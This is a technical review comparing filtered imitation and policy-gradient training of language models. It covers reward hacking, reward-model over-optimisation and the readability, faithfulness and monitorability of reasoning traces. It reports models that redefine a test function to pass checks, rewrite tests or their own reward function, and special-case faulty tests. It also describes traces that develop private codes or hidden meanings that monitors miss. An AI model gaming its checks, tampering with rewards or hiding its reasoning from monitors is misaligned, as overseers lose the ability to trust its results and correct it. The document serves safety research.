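A verifier that runs tests gives the same mark to a program that solves the problem and one that disables the tests. Filtered imitation keeps both programs, and policy gradient rewards both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of the prompts, responses, verifier marks and gradients is not enough to identify which passing responses are hacks, so a developer needs some other check.

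In two experiments from 2024, models learned hacks in this way through expert iteration. In the first, researchers built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks on which a model could score well by behaving badly, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of the sets for 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each of 100 prompts per set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. On the four sets not used in training, hacking became 2.6 times as frequent on average. It rose by 1 percentage point on a task about hiding an incriminating email and by 19 points on a task about choosing code. In the code task, the model could pick either a sound program that failed one mistaken test or a list of special cases that passed every test.

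The reward in that experiment never scored the reasoning, but the reasoning changed too. After training, the model wrote more often about what its user or grader believed and how its response would be evaluated. Such reasoning is useful for gaming many tasks, which may be why the hacking spread.

The second experiment changed how the model generated its samples. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave gpt-4o-mini a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious hacks, from flattering a user's philosophical views to falsifying a checklist. After each task, they fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts. The final task, which they used only for testing, let the model rewrite its own reward function.

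In the standard version, every attempt started afresh, while in the other the model could make up to five attempts in a row, seeing its reward and reflecting on it after each failure. Both versions had the same budget of output tokens. Two of the three standard runs ended early because the model produced too few successes to train on. No standard run led to reward tampering, but two of the three runs with reflection did, though the tampering was very rare. The experiment was small. Its tasks could be passed only by cheating, so every trace the filter kept was a hack, whereas real training sets would usually contain far fewer hacks.

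### Loopholes under policy gradient

*Steering RL Training* describes a loophole that a careless developer could easily create. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checked its code. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. The prompt named the function but did not mention the loophole.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. Under GRPO it found the loophole in every run, usually after 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models hacked in about 79% of test attempts. In another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

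Other models needed more help to learn to hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack also began to misbehave elsewhere. They used DAPO to train four open models on programming contests that had three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most of the settings tried. When the models had instead learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. Both Olmo models did, but only with a wider upper clipping limit and larger groups of attempts.

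Misbehaviour beyond reward hacking varied widely between tests. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of responses on a test about framing a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on each of three other tests. Reward hacking therefore does not reliably come with general misalignment, at least in models of this size.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models with several variations of reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In an example run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that growth was spurious, because weak tests had passed genuine attempts that contained bugs.

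EleutherAI then fine-tuned models to imitate 371 examples of 13 exploits. When tested on 13 other exploits without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. Because the two model families differed so much under the same training, we could learn little about the methods by comparing filtered imitation on one family with policy gradient on another.

Studies of more capable models also link policy gradient to hacking, but they don't compare it with filtered imitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of exploits rose by an average of 43% in non-coding environments and 301% in coding ones. At those averages, a rate of 2% would rise to about 3% in non-coding environments and 8% in coding ones.

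### Finding a hack and repeating it

Neither method can reinforce a hack until the model tries it. Suppose a model tries a certain hack once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that the hack appears at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

A hack that appears in 1 of every 10,000 attempts has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in 192 attempts, and about an 85% chance in 19,200. Chaudhry's comparison of RFT (filtered imitation) and GRPO (policy gradient) gave each method 192 attempts per prompt, or 19,200 across the set of 100 prompts. Because the totals were the same, both methods would have been about equally likely to find such a hack if its rate had stayed constant during training.

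In 19,200 attempts, RFT would find about two hacks on average. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, the filter kept 7,961 traces, so the hacks would make up about 0.024% of the training data. A model that reproduced the data exactly would hack 2.4 times as often as before, which is still only about once in 4,000 attempts. If every later round multiplied the odds of a hack by the same factor, it would take eleven rounds for hacks to make up more than half of the attempts, and most filtered imitation stops well before that.

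GRPO can reinforce a hack in the same update in which the model first finds it. Chaudhry's runs used 64 attempts per update, so a hack with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once every 156 updates. If the first find made the hack ten times as likely, the next would come after about 16 updates, and each further find would shorten the wait. But if the first find barely changed the model, a run of 300 updates could end before the hack became common. The model in *Steering RL Training* began with a higher rate and made 256 attempts per update, enough for about one attempted hack every four or five updates. It could therefore easily find the hack with enough updates left to amplify it.

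GRPO also gives extra weight to hacks on hard problems. Suppose one of 16 attempts passes by hacking and the rest fail. With a right-or-wrong reward, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87, while a correct attempt at a problem the model solves half the time gets +1. Filtered imitation weights these two attempts equally if it pools all the passing traces. If it averages within each prompt instead, the hack counts eight times as much as each correct attempt at the other problem, a larger ratio than GRPO's. The form of filtered imitation therefore matters as much here as the choice between the two methods.

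The way attempts are sampled can affect a model's chance of discovering a hack more than either update rule does. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' tests without any training, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences in which it could reflect on its failures. Other models did so in up to 97% of such sequences. A developer who lets a model retry with feedback before filtering may therefore collect hacks that ordinary policy gradient would never have sampled.

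A model that loses diversity and writes nearly the same solution every time is less likely to come across a rare hack. Filtered imitation that trains only on the latest successes may miss more hacks for this reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

The experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating imitation from policy gradient, though it used them one after the other. Models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. They could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. A hack was any attempt that passed the test without solving the original puzzle, so the researchers could count hacks exactly.

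The researchers collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted when it could not find a solution. They fine-tuned smaller models on the kept traces for five epochs and then trained them with GRPO, still rewarding any attempt that passed the test.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hacking rate |
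|---|---|
| GRPO alone | did not learn to hack |
| Imitation of all passing traces | near zero |
| Imitation of all passing traces, then GRPO | 96.3% (greedy decoding) |
| Imitation with the hacks removed, then GRPO | near zero |

Imitation introduced the 7-billion-parameter model to the hack, and GRPO then made it hack often. Neither method alone produced much hacking in this model, although two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with GRPO alone did learn to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked in about 60% of attempts by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test instead, so the imitated traces seem to have influenced which hack a model learned as well as how often it used one.

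A larger share of hacks in the fine-tuning data led to faster and sometimes more frequent hacking. With 2,000 traces in total, a model from the Qwen2.5-3B family levelled off at about 19% hacking when 5% of the traces were hacks, and at roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. But Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after imitating traces that included hacks.

These results do not show that policy gradient is inherently worse. GRPO sampled new traces from the model at every update, while imitation used a fixed set of traces from a stronger model. Repeated filtered imitation with the same faulty test would also have favoured the hack in each round. Khalifa and colleagues did not try this, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of GRPO's update from that of resampling.

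Removing the hacks once, before fine-tuning, kept hacking near zero throughout GRPO and led to a true success rate of about 78%, the highest of any condition tested. Removing them required an exact check of every trace, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for most real programming tasks.

### Dropping hacks or penalising them

A developer with a monitor that can recognise hacks can either remove the flagged attempts or penalise them. *Steering RL Training* compares these options, but both arms used GRPO, so it does not compare filtered imitation with policy gradient. In the penalty arm, flagged attempts lost their reward for correctness, while in the screening arm they were left out of the update.

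With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. *Steering RL Training* suggests that related behaviour persisted under screening because the model could still earn reward for a correct solution that also replaced the test function.

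Another possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains four correct solutions, four hacks and eight ordinary failures. The table shows each attempt's weight under a right-or-wrong reward. The weights for filtered imitation are shown with their average subtracted, which does not change the expected update on fresh samples.

| Training | Correct solution | Hack | Ordinary failure |
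|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, hacks undetected | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| GRPO, hacks penalised | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, hacks screened out | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Filtered imitation, hacks removed | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Screening inside GRPO treats a hack like an attempt that earned the average reward, which is better than how it treats an honest failure. Filtered imitation removes the hack, just as it removes any other failure. With a perfect monitor and fresh samples, filtered imitation is therefore closer to penalizing hacks than to screening them, so the poor results for screening should not count against filtered imitation.

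When the monitor flagged sound code by mistake, the penalty made the model less likely to write such code. At equal monitor accuracy, the model was about 2.3% better at programming after screening than after the penalty. But in one run, heavy screening removed over half of the attempts, and the few hacks that the monitor missed came to dominate each update.

Penalties and filtering both depend on which hacks the monitor can recognise. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that each method minimised detectable hacking but still produced high rates of undetectable hacking.

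### Over-optimising a learned reward

When a reward model replaces a verifier, hacking is often a matter of degree. The language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores too highly, and its measured score keeps rising after the true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful comparison of this effect under selection and policy gradient.

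They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from its preferences between pairs of responses. The researchers then optimised against a proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original model is

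KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 for the best of four and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, or about 0.9 and 8.5 bits. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, the largest n that the researchers tested.

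PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, because a model can change in many ways that do not affect the reward, so this difference does not show that PPO resists over-optimisation better. The results were much more alike when they compared the methods at equal proxy scores. PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n at first, but it reached a higher peak in gold reward.

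Unlike best-of-n sampling, filtered imitation trains on the responses it selects, so its selection compounds over rounds. Eight ideal rounds of keeping the best of four responses would equal a single selection from 65,536, more than Gao and colleagues tested. Filtered imitation can therefore reach the range where over-optimisation occurs without drawing a large batch. Selection can also do harm much sooner, since in some tests in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward fell as soon as best-of-n sampling began.

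More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) related the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats (1 bit) more divergence. The law fitted both best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the original model's outputs by reward.

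Havrilla and colleagues, by contrast, inferred that PPO limits over-optimisation better than expert iteration, because clipping and a KL penalty keep the model near its starting point and expert iteration has no such protection. They noted that PPO had outperformed expert iteration in earlier work with human preferences, but not in their own experiments on mathematics, where the reward was reliable. They made this inference in their conclusion and did not test it.

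Later evidence only partly supports the remark. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking of a faulty grader but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, most models learned to hack despite KL penalties of up to 0.02. A KL penalty strong enough to block a hack may therefore also block much of the useful learning. Expert iteration can get similar protection by stopping after a few rounds.

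### Hacking learned from honest answers

A perfect filter does not always prevent hacking. In a 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, which it could pass only by writing a special case. With a system prompt that urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing, the model hacked in 28% of its responses.

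They then sampled up to ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked the set by hand. The final set had 146 examples. When they fine-tuned the model on these examples with the original system prompt, it hacked less, as expected. When they removed that prompt from the training data, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning.

The traces may explain this result. All of them ended in an honest solution, but half mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Training without the system prompt taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. In one trace, the model considered adding a special case for the wrong test before choosing the correct logic. Fine-tuning reinforced the whole passage, including the special case the model didn't use.

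The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every case, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers did not train on the solutions without their traces, the most direct test of whether the reasoning caused the effect. They were also almost certain that this mechanism does not explain hacking in current frontier models.

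The result depended on the change of prompt, and STaR makes a similar change when it removes its hints before fine-tuning. Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because it updates the model on the same prompt used to generate the response. Filtering out traces that discuss the tests might help filtered imitation, but selecting on the reasoning can also favour hacks that the trace doesn't mention.

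## Do traces stay readable when only the final answer is scored?

When only the final answer is scored, a person can usually still follow the traces. Early in training, this scoring also tends to make them easier to monitor. They are less likely to stay faithful to the model's actual reasoning. During the training of OpenAI's o3, some ordinary words also took on new meanings that an outside reader could miss.

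Nobody appears to have tested whether filtered imitation would keep traces more readable than policy gradient does. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv, covering papers from 2025 onwards, found no comparison of RFT with policy gradient on legibility at equal accuracy. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's traces instead of its own.

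### The nearest comparisons

An experiment in *Echo Chamber* (2025) compared how policy gradient (PPO) and filtered imitation (expert iteration) affect the format of a trace. Its 150-million-parameter models could write solutions in several formats because their pre-training data mixed three collections of mathematics problems. PPO pushed a model towards one dominant format. After three rounds of expert iteration on a comparable number of training samples, the same starting model still did not strongly favour any format.

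Expert iteration was also less accurate than PPO. With a model pre-trained on repeated copies of one collection, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%. The format may have changed more slowly under expert iteration because the model learned less. *Echo Chamber* suggests it was instead because each round restarted from the same base model. We can't infer much about legibility from either explanation, since a single dominant format can be easy or hard to read.

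Other comparisons change more than the training method. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but both trained the models to be monitorable. The fine-tuning targets came from a teacher model, and fine-tuning made four passes over its data, while reinforcement learning made one. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports higher faithfulness scores for GRPO than for DPO in a 14-billion-parameter model. Like GRPO, DPO is not filtered imitation, because it learns from pairs of better and worse responses and uses the worse ones as negative samples.

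The missing experiment would not take much compute. Chaudhry has published the adapters from the RFT and GRPO comparison, small sets of weights that turn the original model into the trained ones, so anyone could sample traces from both and grade them. The GRPO models were about ten points more accurate, so a fair test would first have to match the models on accuracy.

### The case for imitation

The safety researcher Fabien Roger argues that reinforcement learning lets a model develop "coordination with itself". A model that has only learned to predict human text has had no practice at writing notes for its own use. If its trace helps it, that is most likely because the trace contains information that would also help a person. Hiding a message in the trace would be hard for such a model, because it would have to invent a code and learn to read it within a single attempt. Reinforcement learning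 gives it many attempts to settle on a code, or to learn a deceptive plan so well that it no longer needs to write the plan out.

Roger therefore expects best-of-n sampling from a model that imitates people to be much safer than an equally capable model trained with reinforcement learning, but concedes that many methods lie between the two and that it is unclear where to draw the line.

Abram Demski makes a related argument in *o1 is a bad idea*. When a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the reasoning improves the answer mainly through its meaning, because nobody has trained the model to prompt itself cleverly. o1's training, by contrast, rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. This may improve the reasoning a reader sees, but it may also promote wording that steers the model for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In principle, the model could develop a new internal language.

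Demski doubts that rewarding readable traces would solve the problem, because a trace can look like ordinary English and still contain patterns that people can't read. Paraphrasing each trace during training might remove those patterns, but only if the paraphraser varies everything except the meaning.

Roger and Demski both compare a model trained on its own reasoning with one that has had no such training. Filtered imitation produces the first kind of model. Unlike best-of-n sampling, it changes the model, giving it the practice that worries Roger. Demski's complaint about o1 also applies, because a filter on final answers keeps any reasoning pattern that leads to a correct answer.

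### How filtering could build a private code

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and the hidden rule is to approve Canadians and reject everyone else. Half of the applicants are Canadian. The model begins every trace with either "Now then" or "Let's see". It happens to write "Now then" on 60% of Canadian applications and 40% of the others. It also happens to approve 60% of applications after "Now then" and 40% after "Let's see". If nothing else affects its decision, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

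The filter keeps only traces that end in the right recommendation. Among the kept traces for Canadians, 69% begin with "Now then", because traces with that opening more often led to approval. If fine-tuning reproduces the kept traces exactly, the model becomes better both at writing "Now then" as a code for Canadians and at approving them when the code appears.

| Rounds completed | Phrase matches the applicant's nationality | Recommendation matches the phrase | Right recommendations |
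|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 93% |

After three rounds, a phrase that means nothing to a reader determines the recommendation for almost every application. Best-of-n sampling from the original model could also select correct recommendations, but it would leave the model's link between phrase and nationality at 60%. Policy gradient, like RFT, would strengthen the link. A developer who stopped after one round of RFT would get little of this code, so the protection comes from the small number of rounds.

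The example leaves out that a real model can look back at the application when it writes its recommendation. It therefore doesn't need a code on a task this easy. The pressure to invent one would be stronger on tasks that are too long to solve without writing something down.

### New notation, or no trace at all

Better reasoning may also need language that people do not yet have. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that a model trained on mathematics might invent a better notation, which would probably stay intelligible because a verifier would keep checking its results. Another replied by citing Shinichi Mochizuki, whose supposed proof of the abc conjecture rests on a theory written in something like mathematical English that is still very hard to understand. The reply is persuasive about legibility, because a verifier can confirm that a result is right without making the idea behind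 it easier to follow. Filtered imitation faces the same trade-off between legibility and better reasoning, since a filter that removed unfamiliar notation would also remove any reasoning the notation made possible.

Some commenters thought that a model like o1 might be better for safety than its likely alternatives. One ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

- lightly trained models that work inside a larger program
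- models with long traces and measures to keep them faithful
- models with long traces and no such measures
- models that reason internally, without writing tokens

The same commenter expected the ranking for capability to be the exact reverse, so that companies would move steadily down the list.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the traces of reasoning models did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This result supports keeping even an imperfect trace, but it does not favour either filtered imitation or policy gradient.

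### Reasoning that outlives its use

A trace can be in plain English and still contribute little to the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses as its main example a loan experiment in which Andy Arditi and colleagues rewarded a model for following simple hidden rules, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow such a rule without stating it and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead.

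Arditi then forced the trained model to give its recommendation without writing a trace first. Its recommendations matched the hidden rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation, compared with 99.5% when it wrote a trace. Arditi concludes that the model mostly did not need its trace, and attributes the drop to the model being unused to answering without one.

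That conclusion may be a little too strong. If half of all guesses would be right, a model would score 73.6% by answering correctly without guessing in 47% of cases and guessing in the others. For a score of 81.3%, the share answered without guessing is 63%. The unfamiliar prompt may explain the remaining cases, but the figures are also consistent with the trace helping the model reach its answer in a sizeable minority of cases, or even half.

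The post's central claim is that training reinforces a trace because it correlates with reward, whether or not it caused the reward. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and counted how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute. Training tended to increase these mentions if using the attribute initially correlated with right answers, and to suppress them if it correlated with wrong ones.

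The rules about net income show why. An untrained model that mentions income will usually treat a high income as a reason to approve. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with positive net income, such traces earn reward and become more common. If the rule is to approve applicants with negative net income, such traces lead to wrong answers, and training rewards traces that omit income or play it down. The model's written reasoning then becomes less faithful, even though only the final answer is scored.

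Filtered imitation would do the same, since a filter keeps the whole trace along with the answer. Suppose 10% of traces mention the applicant's nationality and 90% of those are right, while the rest are right half the time. One round of filtering raises the share that mention nationality to 17%. If the model then learns to apply the nationality rule without mentioning it, and all its traces become equally accurate, filtering stops raising the share. This may be why, in Anthropic's tests with leaked answers, reinforcement learning slightly increased the share of traces that admitted to using the leak, but the improvement then stalled.

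After that point, the wording would mostly stop changing under GRPO, which gets no training signal from prompts where every attempt succeeds, but it would keep drifting by chance under filtered imitation.

Reasoning can be useless to the model without hindering a monitor. In an OpenAI experiment that the post discusses, a model trained only on outcomes wrote that it would delete the unit tests and then deleted them. It might have done so without writing anything first, but its trace was legible, and a monitor could tell from it exactly what the model was going to do. The loan traces were just as legible, but a monitor could not have learned the rule from them.

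One reader of the post suspected that a length penalty would remove most vestigial reasoning. The post accepts this but advises against the penalty because it would also encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan task, a model that wrote only what it needed would eventually write nothing, leaving investigators without even an unreliable record of how it once reasoned.

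### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A filter on final answers lets through every lucky guess. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of four-option questions by reasoning and guesses on the rest. It gets another 20% right by luck, so half of the kept traces contain reasoning that did not lead to the answer. Sampling more often does not help, because 100 attempts at a question the model cannot solve would produce about 25 such traces. RFT's arithmetic check catches some of them in word problems, but few subjects have an equally simple check.

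Policy gradient also rewards lucky guesses, and on fresh samples it reinforces them as much as filtered imitation does. The methods differ when filtered imitation makes several passes over a fixed set of traces, because a lucky trace counts as a success on every pass. Policy gradient would sample new answers to the question, and the same guesswork would fail three times out of four.

Right answers are also a poor guide to faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, split each trace into steps and graphed which earlier steps each one logically needs. They then measured how much the model's prediction of a step depended on text outside that graph, which they treated as hidden dependence. Traces with more hidden dependence were not consistently more likely to end in a wrong answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used a different test and found only a weak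 link between accuracy and faithfulness, which was not statistically significant after controlling for differences between models and tasks. Keeping or rewarding traces with right answers therefore does little to select faithful ones.

STaR's hints also let a model write a plausible argument for the correct answer without having used that argument to find it, because the answer is already in the prompt. Researchers create much the same situation when they plant an answer to test faithfulness, but STaR's filter does not reject a trace for using the answer without mentioning it.

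STaR removes the hint before fine-tuning, so the model learns to write a confident derivation in which a decisive step may have no support in the question or the earlier steps. It does not directly learn to conceal a hint that it can see. The hints cause this problem, rather than filtering itself. RFT, RAFT and ReST-EM also filter their samples, but they sample from the question without a hint, as GRPO does.

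Reasoning backwards from a known answer can still improve performance. In *LeAct* (2026), a model wrote traces to fit an expert's actions in games such as Leduc, a simplified form of poker, then scored them in the forward direction. One round beat expert iteration with ordinary traces in every game setting. The model's own backward traces also worked better than an expert's, apparently because they were more compatible with how it reasoned forwards. These results only measure how well the model matched the expert's play, and a trace can help with that without correctly explaining why the expert acted.

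### Monitorability rises early

The most detailed evidence on monitorability comes from *Monitorability as a Free Gift* by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026; a different Xiong from the one who tested RAFT). They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. To test the models, they planted hints in questions and had a larger model judge from each trace whether the hint had swayed the answer.

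The score is the share of swayed answers that the monitor catches times the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56, while one that guesses by coin flip scores about 0.25. The table shows how much the score rose, averaged over the two models.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
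| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score from the first 300 steps, so chance variation between checkpoints would produce a small gain even if training had no effect. The second column measures progress beyond that peak, which is harder. The contrast between early and late training is therefore probably smaller than it looks. Training data clearly mattered, because training Qwen3-4B on science made it much less monitorable on programming questions and on a test for deliberate underperformance.

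Training on hard problems helped readability least. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained one model for 400 steps on mathematics problems that it solved in at least 8 of 16 attempts, and its average score was 0.39. With problems that it solved in one to eight of 16 attempts, the average was 0.21, lower than a coin-flipping monitor would get. They suggest that successes were too rare for the model to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. Filtered imitation would probably have the same difficulty, since it too learns only from prompts with some successes.

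Lower entropy usually went with higher monitorability, and the correlation was about −0.82 for one model on a medical test. If low entropy causes the higher monitorability, filtered imitation might bring the gains sooner, because entropy fell faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. Those gains might then come at the expense of diverse traces. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The models may have become more monitorable without becoming more faithful. In the more monitorable checkpoints, attention from both the trace and the answer to the prompt was higher, while attention from the answer to the trace was lower. A model could therefore mention a hint in its trace and separately use it in its answer. To test for this, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, this measure of faithfulness rose and fell with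 monitorability on most tasks, but the relationship was less regular for the other model.

OpenAI found a similar pattern at a much larger scale. In two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, monitorability increased early and then changed little. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

The two studies varied length at different stages, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI varied how long finished models thought about a question and found that models which think for longer are easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju changed the limit on trace length during training and found that raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. Both results could hold if a looser limit during training encourages rambling, while extra thinking from a finished model gives the monitor more to read.

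It has also become harder to say which frontier models were scored only on their final answers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that some automatic graders could see the traces during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake with models including Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These models' readable traces are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the reasoning isn't scored.

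### Faithfulness often does not

In several experiments, faithfulness stayed the same or declined under policy gradient. Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's trace that supported a different answer from the one the model had reached on its own. They counted an output as faithful if the insertion changed the model's later reasoning or answer and the model explained any change of position. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed this test. Within model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning could lower faithfulness even when accuracy did not fall.

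This is some of the best evidence for imitation, but it does not concern filtered imitation of a model's own traces. Four of the twelve models learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a similar decline in models that answer questions about images. Varying the training images slowed the decline on some tests but did not stop it. In *FaithRL* (2026), the available evidence supported 51.4% of a model's reasoning steps before training, and ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve that share. None of these experiments included a model trained by filtering its own traces, and such a model might have declined too.

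What a model first learns to imitate can affect whether its reasoning stays faithful during later reinforcement learning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compares chess models that first learned from single best moves with models that learned from longer lines of play. Reinforcement learning made both kinds choose better moves. However, the models that had learned from single moves began to give final moves unconnected to their reasoning, as if the reasoning were a rationalisation of a move already chosen, while the models that had learned from longer lines mostly stayed faithful.

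Reinforcement learning also reduced hallucinations in the chess traces, so a trace can become more accurate about the board but less faithful about why the move was chosen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on full reasoning traces, rather than on answers alone, made its reasoning more faithful before reinforcement learning began.

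### Legibility depends on the reader

Studies of legibility usually use language models as graders. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate whether a person could follow a trace and, separately, whether the trace contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored well on both. The ratings measure ordinary behaviour and do not show whether a model could evade a monitor if it tried.

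*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports more problems with readability. It used a model to score traces for meaningless text, with higher scores being worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.30, and models distilled from it scored about 3.3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version that went straight to reinforcement learning and is known for mixing languages, scored 4.59. The models trained by imitation appear more readable here, but they copied a stronger model. The R1 result is also disputed, since other people who have read many of its traces say they were easy to follow.

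The clearest case of language changing during training comes from o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in the traces, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or overseeing the model rather than to anything in the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to notice this.

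These words are ordinary English, so a check for gibberish would pass them, but a monitor that took "scoreboard" literally could misread the trace. Although the language became harder to interpret, the traces disclosed more of what developers would want to know. On alignment tests, the share of traces in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single readability score can therefore mislead. OpenAI had no imitation-trained version of o3 to compare it with, so the change in vocabulary cannot be attributed to policy gradient in particular.

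A trace that a strong model can follow may also be too terse for a weaker one, which matters if developers use cheap models as monitors. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the start of a stronger model's correct trace and asked them to finish the problem. A trace scored well if the weak models succeeded across many cut-off points. The study covered about 84,000 traces from 12 open models.

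More accurate models tended to score lower for legibility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% but came eleventh for legibility. The trade-off is not inevitable, though, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came first and third for legibility and tied for the highest accuracy outside the GPT-OSS family, at 70%. On mathematics, models with higher legibility scores were easier for a weak monitor to check for errors. On graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for trace length.

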